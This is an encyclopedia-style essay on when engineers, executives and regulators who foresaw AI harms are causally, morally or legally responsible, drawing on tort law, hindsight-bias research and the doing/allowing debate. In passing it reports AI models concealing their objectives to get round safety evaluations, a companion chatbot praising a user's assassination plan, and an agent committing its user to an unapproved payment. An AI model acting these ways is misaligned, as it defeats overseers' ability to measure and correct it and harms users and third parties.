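# Responsibility for AI harms among people who foresaw them and did not act

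## The question and the kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for foreseen harm is a question in ethics and law about people who expected a harm and could have acted against it, but did not act before it happened. In artificial intelligence (AI), it arises for the engineers who test a system, the executives who release it and the officials who oversee the industry, since any of them may learn of a danger before the public does. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned a user's account in June 2025 without telling the police, eight months before that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

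Most of the concepts come from cases that don't involve computers. Suppose a heating engineer tells a landlord in writing that the boiler flue in one of his flats is cracked and could leak carbon monoxide. The landlord puts the report in a drawer, and three weeks later the gas kills a tenant. Most people would call the landlord responsible, and they would probably be right. But "responsible" covers several separate claims, and evidence for one may not prove another.

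### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped bring it about. That carries no blame by itself. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a laboratory scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of toxin that kills her colleagues. She is only causally responsible. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, meaning that others would have good reason to blame or punish her in particular. Moral responsibility depends on what a person could expect as well as what they intended. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They clearly caused it, but it is doubtful that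 they deserve blame.

Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court or public agency can impose on a person under legal rules. It overlaps with moral responsibility, but a person can have either without the other. Liability can depend on luck. If a second landlord files away the same report but his boiler happens to last until the building is demolished, anyone who judges people by their choices will see little moral difference between the two men. Yet only the first owes compensation, because nobody in the second building has lost anything. Criminal courts also give weight to outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* points out that they punish attempted murder differently from murder, even though the intention may be the same.

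Conversely, a person can owe money without having done wrong. On the usual view, a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase ought to pay something, even if nobody would blame him. Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher of law, treats this as a question about who should bear the loss. If the customer pays nothing, the shopkeeper bears all of it.

H.L.A. Hart, whose essays shaped much of the modern debate, thought law and morals should differ here. In his view, legal rules exist to let people know in advance what consequences a choice will have, not to grade wickedness. This creates a difficulty in some AI cases, because the duties now in dispute were not written down when the events took place. A person may deserve blame for ignoring a danger that no statute required them to act on.

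Blame and liability concern the past, but by "responsibilities" people usually mean duties about the future. A ship's captain, for example, is responsible for the ship's safety before anything has happened to it. If the ship is wrecked, others hold him responsible because he had that duty and might have prevented the wreck by taking the duty more seriously. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, defends the general principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand.

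Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply Duff's principle to the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She did not foresee that message and could not have controlled it, because the agent handles dozens of items every hour. They propose asking whether her instructions to the agent, and her checks on it afterwards, were good enough for someone in her position. They argue that she owes an explanation even if she turns out to have done nothing wrong. They call this answerability and distinguish it from blameworthiness.

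Much of the disagreement over who is to blame for AI harms is about what duties people had. Two people can agree on what an engineer knew and when, yet disagree about blame because one thinks engineers should report a harm they foresee to the police and the other thinks reporting is the company's job. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with euthanasia, where observers who agree on what a doctor did will praise or condemn it depending on what they think doctors owe the dying.

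### What a charge of culpable inaction must show

To hold someone culpable for not acting, an accuser must show that the person knew of the danger, had a duty to act, was able to act, and would have made a difference by acting. If any of these is missing, the charge fails or becomes a lesser one.

*Knowledge.* Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). In its running example, John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John's mistake seems to excuse him, but much less so if he had not bothered to read a warning sign above the button, since most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse when it is the person's own fault. So "knew" in the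 test has to include some of what a person ought to have known, and how much is a hard question. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers have a duty to find out, within reason, what harm their systems may be doing, and that failing to find out is already a breach, whether or not the harm occurs. The landlord is an easier case because he had been told in writing.

A bystander who knows just as much may have no legal duty to act. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal law that many US states have drawn on. It allows a conviction for a pure failure to act only if the definition of the offence expressly covers omissions or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A landlord will often have such a duty. A neighbour who overheard the engineer has none in most US states, though many people would think badly of her for keeping quiet. How badly depends on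 whether letting a harm happen is as wrong as causing it, which is an old dispute in ethics.

*Ability.* The *Model Penal Code* also limits criminal liability for omissions to acts the person was physically capable of performing. In organisations, ability depends mostly on authority, money and time. A junior tester cannot recall a product, but she can write to someone who can, so she can be blamed only for failing to write.

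The hardest part to establish is often that acting would have made a *difference*, because this concerns something that never happened. The tenant would have lived if the landlord had shut off the boiler, but might have kept the heating on if he had only telephoned. When the missing act is a warning, the difference it would have made depends on how other people would have responded. The police might have dismissed the tip, or the board might have overruled its safety team. Someone who neglects a duty that would have changed nothing has still neglected it and may lose a job over it, but the accuser can no longer say that the neglect caused the death.

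### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Lawyers grade fault partly by a person's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a babysitter who forgets a child's dietary restrictions and serves food the child is allergic to. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, whether or not one noticed the risk, so the babysitter is negligent even though she meant no harm. Negligence is generally enough for liability in a civil suit for damages. Criminal negligence under the *Model Penal Code* also requires that the risk be substantial and unjustifiable, and that the failure to see it be a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.

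Recklessness is knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A man with epilepsy knows he could have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway, has one, and badly injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it crashed, but he did have control when he chose to drive, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats that earlier choice as enough to make him morally responsible. Whether a court would call him reckless depends on details the example leaves out. If his doctor had cleared him to drive after ten years without a seizure, the risk would be small and arguably justified.

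People who foresaw a harm can be accused of recklessness, which is graver than negligence, because they were aware of the risk. Internal emails and test reports matter so much in litigation because they can show this awareness. But awareness alone does not make someone reckless. Every car manufacturer knows that some of its customers will die on the road, and hardly anyone thinks it reckless to sell cars. Similarly, if an AI company expects a small share of its millions of users to misuse a product, showing that it was reckless also requires showing that the risk was serious and that the company had no good reason to take it.

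Strict liability is liability to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Someone who hires a car may have to cover part of the repairs after an accident that was another driver's fault, because the contract puts that risk on the hirer. Legislatures and courts have imposed the same kind of liability for some dangerous activities and defective products. The claimant still has to prove the harm and its cause, but the defendant's state of mind is mostly irrelevant. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, argues that the law ought to follow moral blame, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that anyone who takes this view must regard strict liability as illegitimate. Ripstein would answer that the victim, as well as the culprit, has a claim to fair treatment.

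### What can happen to someone who failed to act

The landlord faces four possible consequences, and each needs different proof.

The tenant's family can sue the landlord for compensation. In a US civil court, they normally have to show that their account is more likely true than not, as Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings* describes. Certain claims, particularly those involving fraud, require clear and convincing evidence, which EBSCO's *Standards of proof* explains as evidence that a claim is highly probable. The family must prove the death and its cause. If they sue in negligence, they must also prove that a careful landlord would have dealt with the flue, but they don't have to prove that he read the engineer's report.

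A regulatory penalty is a fine or an order from a public agency for breaking a rule, and it often doesn't require a victim. A housing authority might fine the landlord for skipping a compulsory gas inspection even if nobody was harmed, and it might not have to consider his state of mind. Even the *Model Penal Code*, which otherwise requires a guilty state of mind, makes an exception for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended liability without fault.

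To convict someone of a crime, the prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, including the defendant's state of mind. A jury might think the landlord probably read the report and still have to acquit him of an offence that requires recklessness. The family could win their civil suit on the same evidence.

Loss of office has the loosest requirements. Loss of confidence is enough for a board to dismiss a chief executive, or for a prime minister to dismiss a minister. Neither has to go to court or meet a fixed standard of proof. Barring someone from running companies is more serious and normally requires a formal finding against them.

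### Who knows, and who can act

Researchers and other employees tend to learn of problems first because they run the tests and read the flagged conversations. Their knowledge is detailed but often uncertain, and few of them can hold back a release. They can press a manager, refuse to work on something, resign, or take the matter outside the company at some risk to their careers.

Executives can delay a launch, pay for more testing or call the police. Directors, who oversee the executives and may meet only a few times a year, depend heavily on what the executives choose to show them, though they can demand more. A director who never heard of a danger may have been unlucky, or may have sat on the board for years without asking why bad news did not reach it.

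Regulators and legislators usually learn of dangers late and at second hand, through incident reports, complaints, the press or employees who have gone public. Unlike companies, they can bind all competitors at once, but regulators have only the powers that legislatures grant them, and legislatures are slow. Both deal with general dangers and will seldom know about a particular user or test result.

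The person with the best evidence therefore often lacks the authority to use it, and a company can, in a loose sense, know something that nobody in charge of it knows. Judging all three groups by one standard would be unfair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, in discussing degrees of responsibility, that holding someone fully responsible is inappropriate if the task they faced was unrealistic for them.

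### The responsibility gap

Much of the philosophical writing on AI and blame is about a different problem, the "responsibility gap". Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can behave in ways nobody could have predicted, so no human can fairly be held responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle the problem, and places various proposed repairs between them.

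The argument for a responsibility gap loses its main premise when somebody expected the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that there may be a gap when the consequences of using a system are unforeseeable, but finds none when people foresaw the consequences, should have foreseen them, chose freely, and helped cause the outcome.

The two problems overlap. Even if everyone at an AI company knows that some conversations will go badly, nobody there can predict the exact sentence a chatbot will produce or which user will act on it. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that foreseeing a general class of failure helps to establish a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. The paper argues, however, that this foresight does not settle how to divide the fault when several parties contributed to the harm.

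## What counts as having foreseen a harm

People who say that an AI company "knew" may mean that its chief executive once called the technology dangerous, that its testers had measured how often a model misbehaves, or that an employee had read one user's threats. Each is a kind of foresight, but they call for very different responses.

### From a general danger to a particular user

The most general kind of knowledge is that a technology could cause a certain kind of harm. In 2023 hundreds of people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it alongside remarks by the executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable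 than people, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%.

These statements create a duty to investigate the risk, but they can hardly oblige anyone to take a particular step, because nobody could tell from them how a disaster would happen or what would prevent it. Someone who believes that a product might kill a great many people, and who controls the budget, ought to pay for tests and for staff with the authority to act on bad results. A professor who signed the same statement has no product to test and owes much less.

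*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts, who could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. They held the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it most responsible for addressing the risks, and thought users and the public were most exposed to them.

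Testing can replace a general worry with a measured failure rate for a particular model. Developers publish many such results in system cards, the reports that describe a new model's abilities and faults. Suppose a card shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations. At 50 million conversations a day, that is about 500 a day. The company can be almost certain that these conversations will happen, even though it can't name the people who will be in them. It has to reduce the rate or be able to justify tolerating what remains, and it can't honestly tell customers that the problem doesn't occur.

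A specific warning concerns an identifiable person or thing. Examples are the engineer's letter to the landlord about his boiler and a flagged account, such as the one OpenAI banned eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But a warning can be specific about a person and still be weak evidence of what that person will do. A service with ten million users might have ten who are planning an attack. If its software catches nine of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users, it still produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. A company with a raw flag therefore has a duty to have a competent person read the conversations soon. If that person finds a credible plan, the company knows far more and has to decide what to do about the user.

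A company's chat logs sometimes contain a warning that nobody has read. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the Replika app in December 2021 that he was an assassin. The chatbot replied, "I'm impressed." He then described a plan to kill the Queen, and police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. A company doesn't know something merely because its servers store it. Whether it ought to have known depends on what monitoring was reasonable, and a company that already knows some users confide violent plans has more reason to monitor.

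### What safety documents prove

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A company that does this must tell investors what could go wrong, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of these "risk factors" in the 335-page filing. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic wrote that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention.

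These passages would help a claimant, because Anthropic could hardly tell a court that nobody there had imagined such a harm. But they are poor evidence of anything more precise, such as how likely the company thought any one harm was. Lawyers draft risk factors to protect a company from its own shareholders, so they have reason to list every risk they can think of. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. That also matters legally, because warning shareholders that people may misuse a product does nothing to protect the person a user attacks.

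According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in the filing that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". This admission is more informative than the talk of extinction because it concerns a flaw in the company's own safety measurements. A low failure rate is weak reassurance if the model can tell that it is being tested, and a developer who knows this has less excuse for relying on that rate.

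*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine the AI system as well as the paperwork. It treats the system's capacity to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. The aim is to trace fault back to the people who built or used the system. If an agent's planning log listed a harm as a likely side effect, the developer would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But the log would date from the day of the accident, so it could not show what anyone knew when they released the system.

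### The type of harm or its exact mechanism

Courts also have to decide how closely the harm that a defendant foresaw must match the harm that happened. British judges have usually required only the kind of harm to match, not the details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a child burning himself on a lamp was enough, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

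A year later the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* the other way. A factory worker had knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man standing nearby. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, because nobody then knew that heat would make the cover react as it did. The two cases are hard to distinguish except by how the judges chose to describe what happened.

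Like the Edinburgh workers, AI developers nearly always know what sorts of things their systems get wrong but seldom know how the next failure will come about. *Acting with AI* describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Nobody foresaw that particular deal, but any developer could have foreseen that an agent with the power to negotiate might commit its user to a payment he hadn't approved. The developer has a case to answer in negligence only if the judge adopts this broader description of the harm.

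A prospectus or a signed statement about the dangers of AI is useful evidence if the claimant only has to show that the defendant foresaw the type of harm, but nearly useless if the claimant has to show that the defendant foresaw the mechanism. Krook sets out the familiar argument that developers can't be responsible because they can't predict what an agent will do. This argument assumes that responsibility requires foreseeing the mechanism. California has ruled out the crudest version of it. *Acting with AI* explains that, under the state's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't use the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

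A very broad description, such as "an AI system might hurt someone", is true of every system on the market, so it can't separate careless developers from careful ones. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, ties the description to whatever made the conduct careless. A man who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots somebody, but not if the child drops it on somebody's toe, because the risk of a shooting is what made handing it over careless. On that approach, a company that never tested an agent's spending limits would be responsible for the Davos sponsorship, but not for a rude email the agent sent the same night. I think this is the most workable rule for AI, although lawyers will still argue over what made the company careless.

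### How likely a harm has to be

Foreseeing a harm doesn't always oblige anyone to prevent it, because some precautions cost more than they are worth. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as algebra. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the injury and *L* the size of the loss, a defendant who skips the precaution is negligent when

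*B* < *P* × *L*.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) calls the Hand formula the fundamental description of reasonable care in treatises on the subject. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice the formula's *P* has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on extra safeguards that would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The expected saving is $50 million, which is more than the safeguards cost, so the developer ought to pay for them. They would be worth their cost as long as they cut the risk by at least 1 in 2,500.

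If other experts think the safeguards would cut the risk by only 1 in 100,000, the expected saving falls to $500,000, and the same $20 million looks like waste. Disagreements this large do occur. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower.

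Whether averaging the two estimates favors the safeguards depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 gives an expected saving of about $25 million, so the developer should pay for them. The geometric mean, 1 in 10,000, gives $5 million, so the developer shouldn't. If both groups of experts deserve equal trust, the ordinary average is the right one for an expected loss, and it depends mostly on the higher estimate. Here the safeguards are worth buying if the experts who gave that estimate have at least about a 40% chance of being right. A developer therefore can't avoid responsibility merely by finding a qualified expert who disagrees, but needs good reasons to trust that expert more than the others.

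Surveys don't provide a neutral figure either. When researchers asked AI specialists in 2023 about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts give substantially different answers when the wording changes. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues against using a single probability at all, because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It compares the problem to rolling a six-sided die when you have seen only three faces, one of which has a star. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a single number would hide how little you know.

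When a developer doesn't know whether safeguards are worth buying, finding out is itself a precaution. Suppose a $1 million study could establish which camp is right about the safeguards, and each camp is equally likely to be right. Buying the safeguards without the study costs $20 million. Commissioning the study first, and buying them only if the pessimists are right, costs about $11 million on average, including the small loss left unprevented if the pessimists are wrong. Skipping the study would therefore be careless. For the largest risks, however, nobody knows how to run such a study, and Hand's formula gives no firm answer.

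### When ignorance is an excuse

Some people stay ignorant on purpose. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that bought a French company's deep fryer and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer was made for sale outside the US and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He found none, and Pentalpha later argued that it hadn't known about the French company's patent.

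The Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as knowing, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court considered this standard more demanding than recklessness or negligence. A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but the Court thought that test too weak because it required neither a belief in high probability nor any active effort to avoid the truth.

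*Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, where it is well established. The doctrine is hard to satisfy in AI cases. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25% probably doesn't believe it "highly probable", so declining to look further would be recklessness at most. A laboratory that cancelled a test because it expected the test to show its model helping people make poisons would come much closer to meeting the standard.

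Wilful blindness is an easy case for philosophers because the ignorance begins with a knowing choice. Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that ignorance excuses in nearly every other case. If a product manager releases a chatbot without knowing that it gives children dangerous advice, Rosen holds that she is to blame for the release only if she is to blame for not knowing. That requires an earlier blameworthy failure to find out, such as not reading a test report. If she skipped the report because she sincerely thought it was about another model, we have to ask whether she is to blame for that belief too. She is blameworthy only if the chain ends at a moment when she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway. Rosen thinks such moments are hard to identify, so we should rarely be confident that anyone is blameworthy.

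Rosen applies the argument to moral mistakes as well as factual ones. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If an executive reasons like this in good faith and is wrong, Rosen's view may excuse him even though he knows the danger.

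Many philosophers reject this conclusion. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A problem there distracts her and she forgets the dog, which collapses. She never knowingly did wrong, yet most people would blame her. Sher argues that a failure to notice can be attributed to a person as much as a choice can, because it comes from her own attitudes and habits of attention. In a 2008 reply to Rosen, William FitzPatrick blames people who could reasonably have been expected to find out but failed to because of faults such as laziness or arrogance.

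Rosen can answer that the woman in the car park could not choose to remember. That answer has some force for a distracted parent, but much less for somebody whose job is to notice. The head of a safety team has accepted pay and authority in return for watching for certain dangers, and she has colleagues and checklists to make up for lapses of memory. If she never asks why the test reports have stopped arriving, I think it is fair to blame her, even if she never thought she was doing wrong.

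### Judging old warnings after the harm

People who ask what someone should have noticed usually know what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of that knowledge in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In one, students read a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using different events and often telling people a false outcome. In every comparison, people who were told an outcome had happened rated it more likely on average than people who weren't, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

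Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." An old safety memo can likewise seem more important after the harm has occurred.

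FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat the study. One succeeded, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failed. Researchers have also found hindsight bias among surgeons, other doctors and voters, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on this one experiment.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested hindsight bias on a negligence case, using 76 Stanford undergraduates. One group listened to a city committee deciding whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case debris caused a flood. The other participants heard nearly the same evidence in a trial, after the city had decided against hiring a watchman and a flood had damaged a bakery. The watchman would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so by Hand's formula the city should hire him if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of the committee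 group wanted to hire him, but 57% of the trial group found the city liable for not doing so. The judge had warned about half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how things could have gone differently, but this had no measurable effect.

The evidence in both versions included a written warning. A city engineer had described how ice or debris might cause a flood, and a memorandum recommended that the city consider hiring a winter operator. Three quarters of the people who heard this without knowing the outcome still decided against paying for one. So the fact that someone ignored a warning doesn't show that they were careless. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) blames hindsight for the 2012 conviction of Italian earthquake experts, which appeal judges later largely overturned.

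The experiment is limited because its participants were students who decided alone, and because a trial leads people to assign blame in a way that a committee meeting doesn't. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that the committee group may have been the one that was wrong, if people tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet. That possibility matters for AI, where the worst predicted harms have no precedent.

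An outcome can also be fair evidence of how large a risk was, which is the theme of *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*. Suppose two groups of experts seem equally credible, and one thinks an accident is 100 times more likely than the other does. If the accident then happens, the odds that the pessimists were right rise from even to 100 to 1. It would be silly to ignore that when deciding what to do next. But negligence depends on what the defendant had reason to believe beforehand, when the odds were still even.

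Investigators can partly correct for hindsight by asking people who don't know the outcome. For a flagged account, they could mix the file with others from the same month that weren't followed by an attack, remove anything that reveals what happened later, and ask experienced reviewers which users they would have reported to the police. If the reviewers pick out the attacker's file and few others, the criticism of the company doesn't depend on hindsight. If they pick out fifty, a fair judge would also want to know how reporting all fifty would have affected the people who were never going to hurt anyone.

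## When failing to act is as blameworthy as causing harm

People who saw a harm coming and kept quiet often defend themselves by saying they did nothing. That defence assumes that letting a harm happen is less wrong than causing it, which philosophers dispute. It also assumes that they did nothing, but some of them built or sold the thing that caused the harm.

### Killing and letting die

The best-known attack on the defence comes from medical ethics. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, objected to an American Medical Association policy that let doctors stop extraordinary treatment of dying patients but condemned mercy killing. He imagines two men who will each inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones creeps into the bathroom meaning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls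 face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push him under if he has to, and watches him drown.

Rachels thinks Jones behaved as badly as Smith. The two cases differ only in that Smith killed a boy and Jones let one die, so he concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. He says most real killings seem worse than most real cases of letting someone die because murderers usually have worse motives than doctors who let patients die.

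Few people want to defend Jones, but it's harder to generalize from this pair of cases to all the others. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* opens with a pair that suggests the opposite conclusion. You are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, your passengers will die. It seems permissible to drive on. If instead the boulder is blocking the road, and you can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie, pushing it seems wrong, although your motive and the number of deaths are the same. If the bathtub cases proved that killing is never worse in itself than letting die, these cases would prove that it sometimes is.

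Shelly Kagan turned this into a general objection in 1988, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. Rachels assumes that if killing matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases, as though wrongness were a sum to which killing always added the same amount. Kagan asks why moral factors should add up rather than multiply or combine in some other way. A knife and fork, an example from *The Significance of Value Additivity*, are much more useful together than either is alone, so you would learn little about a fork's usefulness by comparing meals eaten without a knife. Kagan attacks the distinction between doing and allowing harm elsewhere, but he thinks this argument against it fails.

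Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them, because their right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped. This view fits both pairs. Saving two lives is a good enough reason to leave Charlie where he is, but not to crush him. Jones has no good reason at all for failing to help, so it makes no difference that failing to help is easier to justify.

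According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn drew a comparison with privacy. The police may enter your home in circumstances where a neighbour may not, so your right to keep the police out is weaker. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. In Quinn's view, blame depends much more on motive and on the harm the person expected than on how strong the right was.

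If he is correct, someone who foresaw a harm and let it happen needs an excuse, though it can be weaker than the one required of someone who caused the harm. Without an excuse, they deserve about as much blame as a person who caused the same harm from the same motive. The landlord who filed away the engineer's report on his boiler did so to save money. He is a better man than Jones because he didn't want his tenant to die, but the fact that he only failed to act does little to reduce his blame.

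### Withdrawing a safeguard

A person can let a harm happen by acting. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan imagines a man who jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy seems to have killed him. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, the firefighter seems only to have let the man die. Philosophers call these "safety net" cases.

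McMahan proposes that removing a protection counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs continuing effort from them or hasn't started to work. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

The enemy's malice may distort our judgement of him, so *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* gives both people the same good motive. Each wants the net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. A man seems to be within his rights if he takes his own net, but not if he takes the jumper's. Some philosophers treat all such removals as doing harm, and others treat them all as allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a separate category, "enabling", which they think is easier to justify than doing harm and harder to justify than allowing it.

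AI companies often remove protections. Suppose one switches off a filter that stops its chatbot from explaining how to take an overdose. The filter runs by itself and was already blocking such requests, so by McMahan's test the company is doing harm. If the company had relied on staff to review those conversations, disbanding the team would count only as allowing harm, because the protection lasted only as long as the company kept paying them. It would be strange if a company could make it easier to justify abandoning its safeguards by choosing ones that need constant upkeep.

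The test gives this odd result because it was designed for rescuers like the firefighter, who didn't start the fire. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, asked whether the person started the sequence of events that led to the harm or only let it continue. When a chatbot tells a depressed teenager how to take an overdose, the company's own product is part of that sequence. Removing the filter, or the staff, is more like taking the guard off a saw in your own factory than moving a net.

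The company is closer to a rescuer if its chatbot played no part in the danger. Suppose a man plans an attack without the chatbot's help and mentions it in a conversation with the chatbot. If the company used to scan for such plans and then stopped, it has withdrawn aid from the victims, and McMahan's test applies much better.

It also matters who has a claim to the safeguard. If a company sells parents a subscription by promising a child-safety filter and later removes the filter without telling them, the parents can say the company took something that was theirs. A stranger attacked by a user can't say this, because the stranger never bought anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiona Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms and conventions that nobody has settled yet.

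### When acting would have made no difference

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wrote a standard book on responsibility and control, imagine a man who sees a child struggling in the sea. He thinks he could save the child but decides not to bother, and the child drowns. He doesn't know that sharks in the water between them would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that he isn't responsible for not saving the child, because he couldn't have done it. He may still be responsible for deciding not to bother and for not trying. Clarke (2011) agrees in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*.

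Actions seem to differ from omissions. Suppose Matthew rescues a child, and a hidden observer who can control his mind would have forced him to do it if he had seriously considered refusing. Matthew couldn't have avoided saving the child, yet he did it on his own and may deserve the credit. This might suggest that you have to be able to do otherwise to be responsible for an omission, but not for an action.

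Harry Frankfurt found a case that doesn't fit this contrast. There are no sharks, but a hidden observer would have stopped John from deciding to help. The observer never intervenes, because John never seriously considers helping. John couldn't have saved the child, but he still seems responsible for not doing so.

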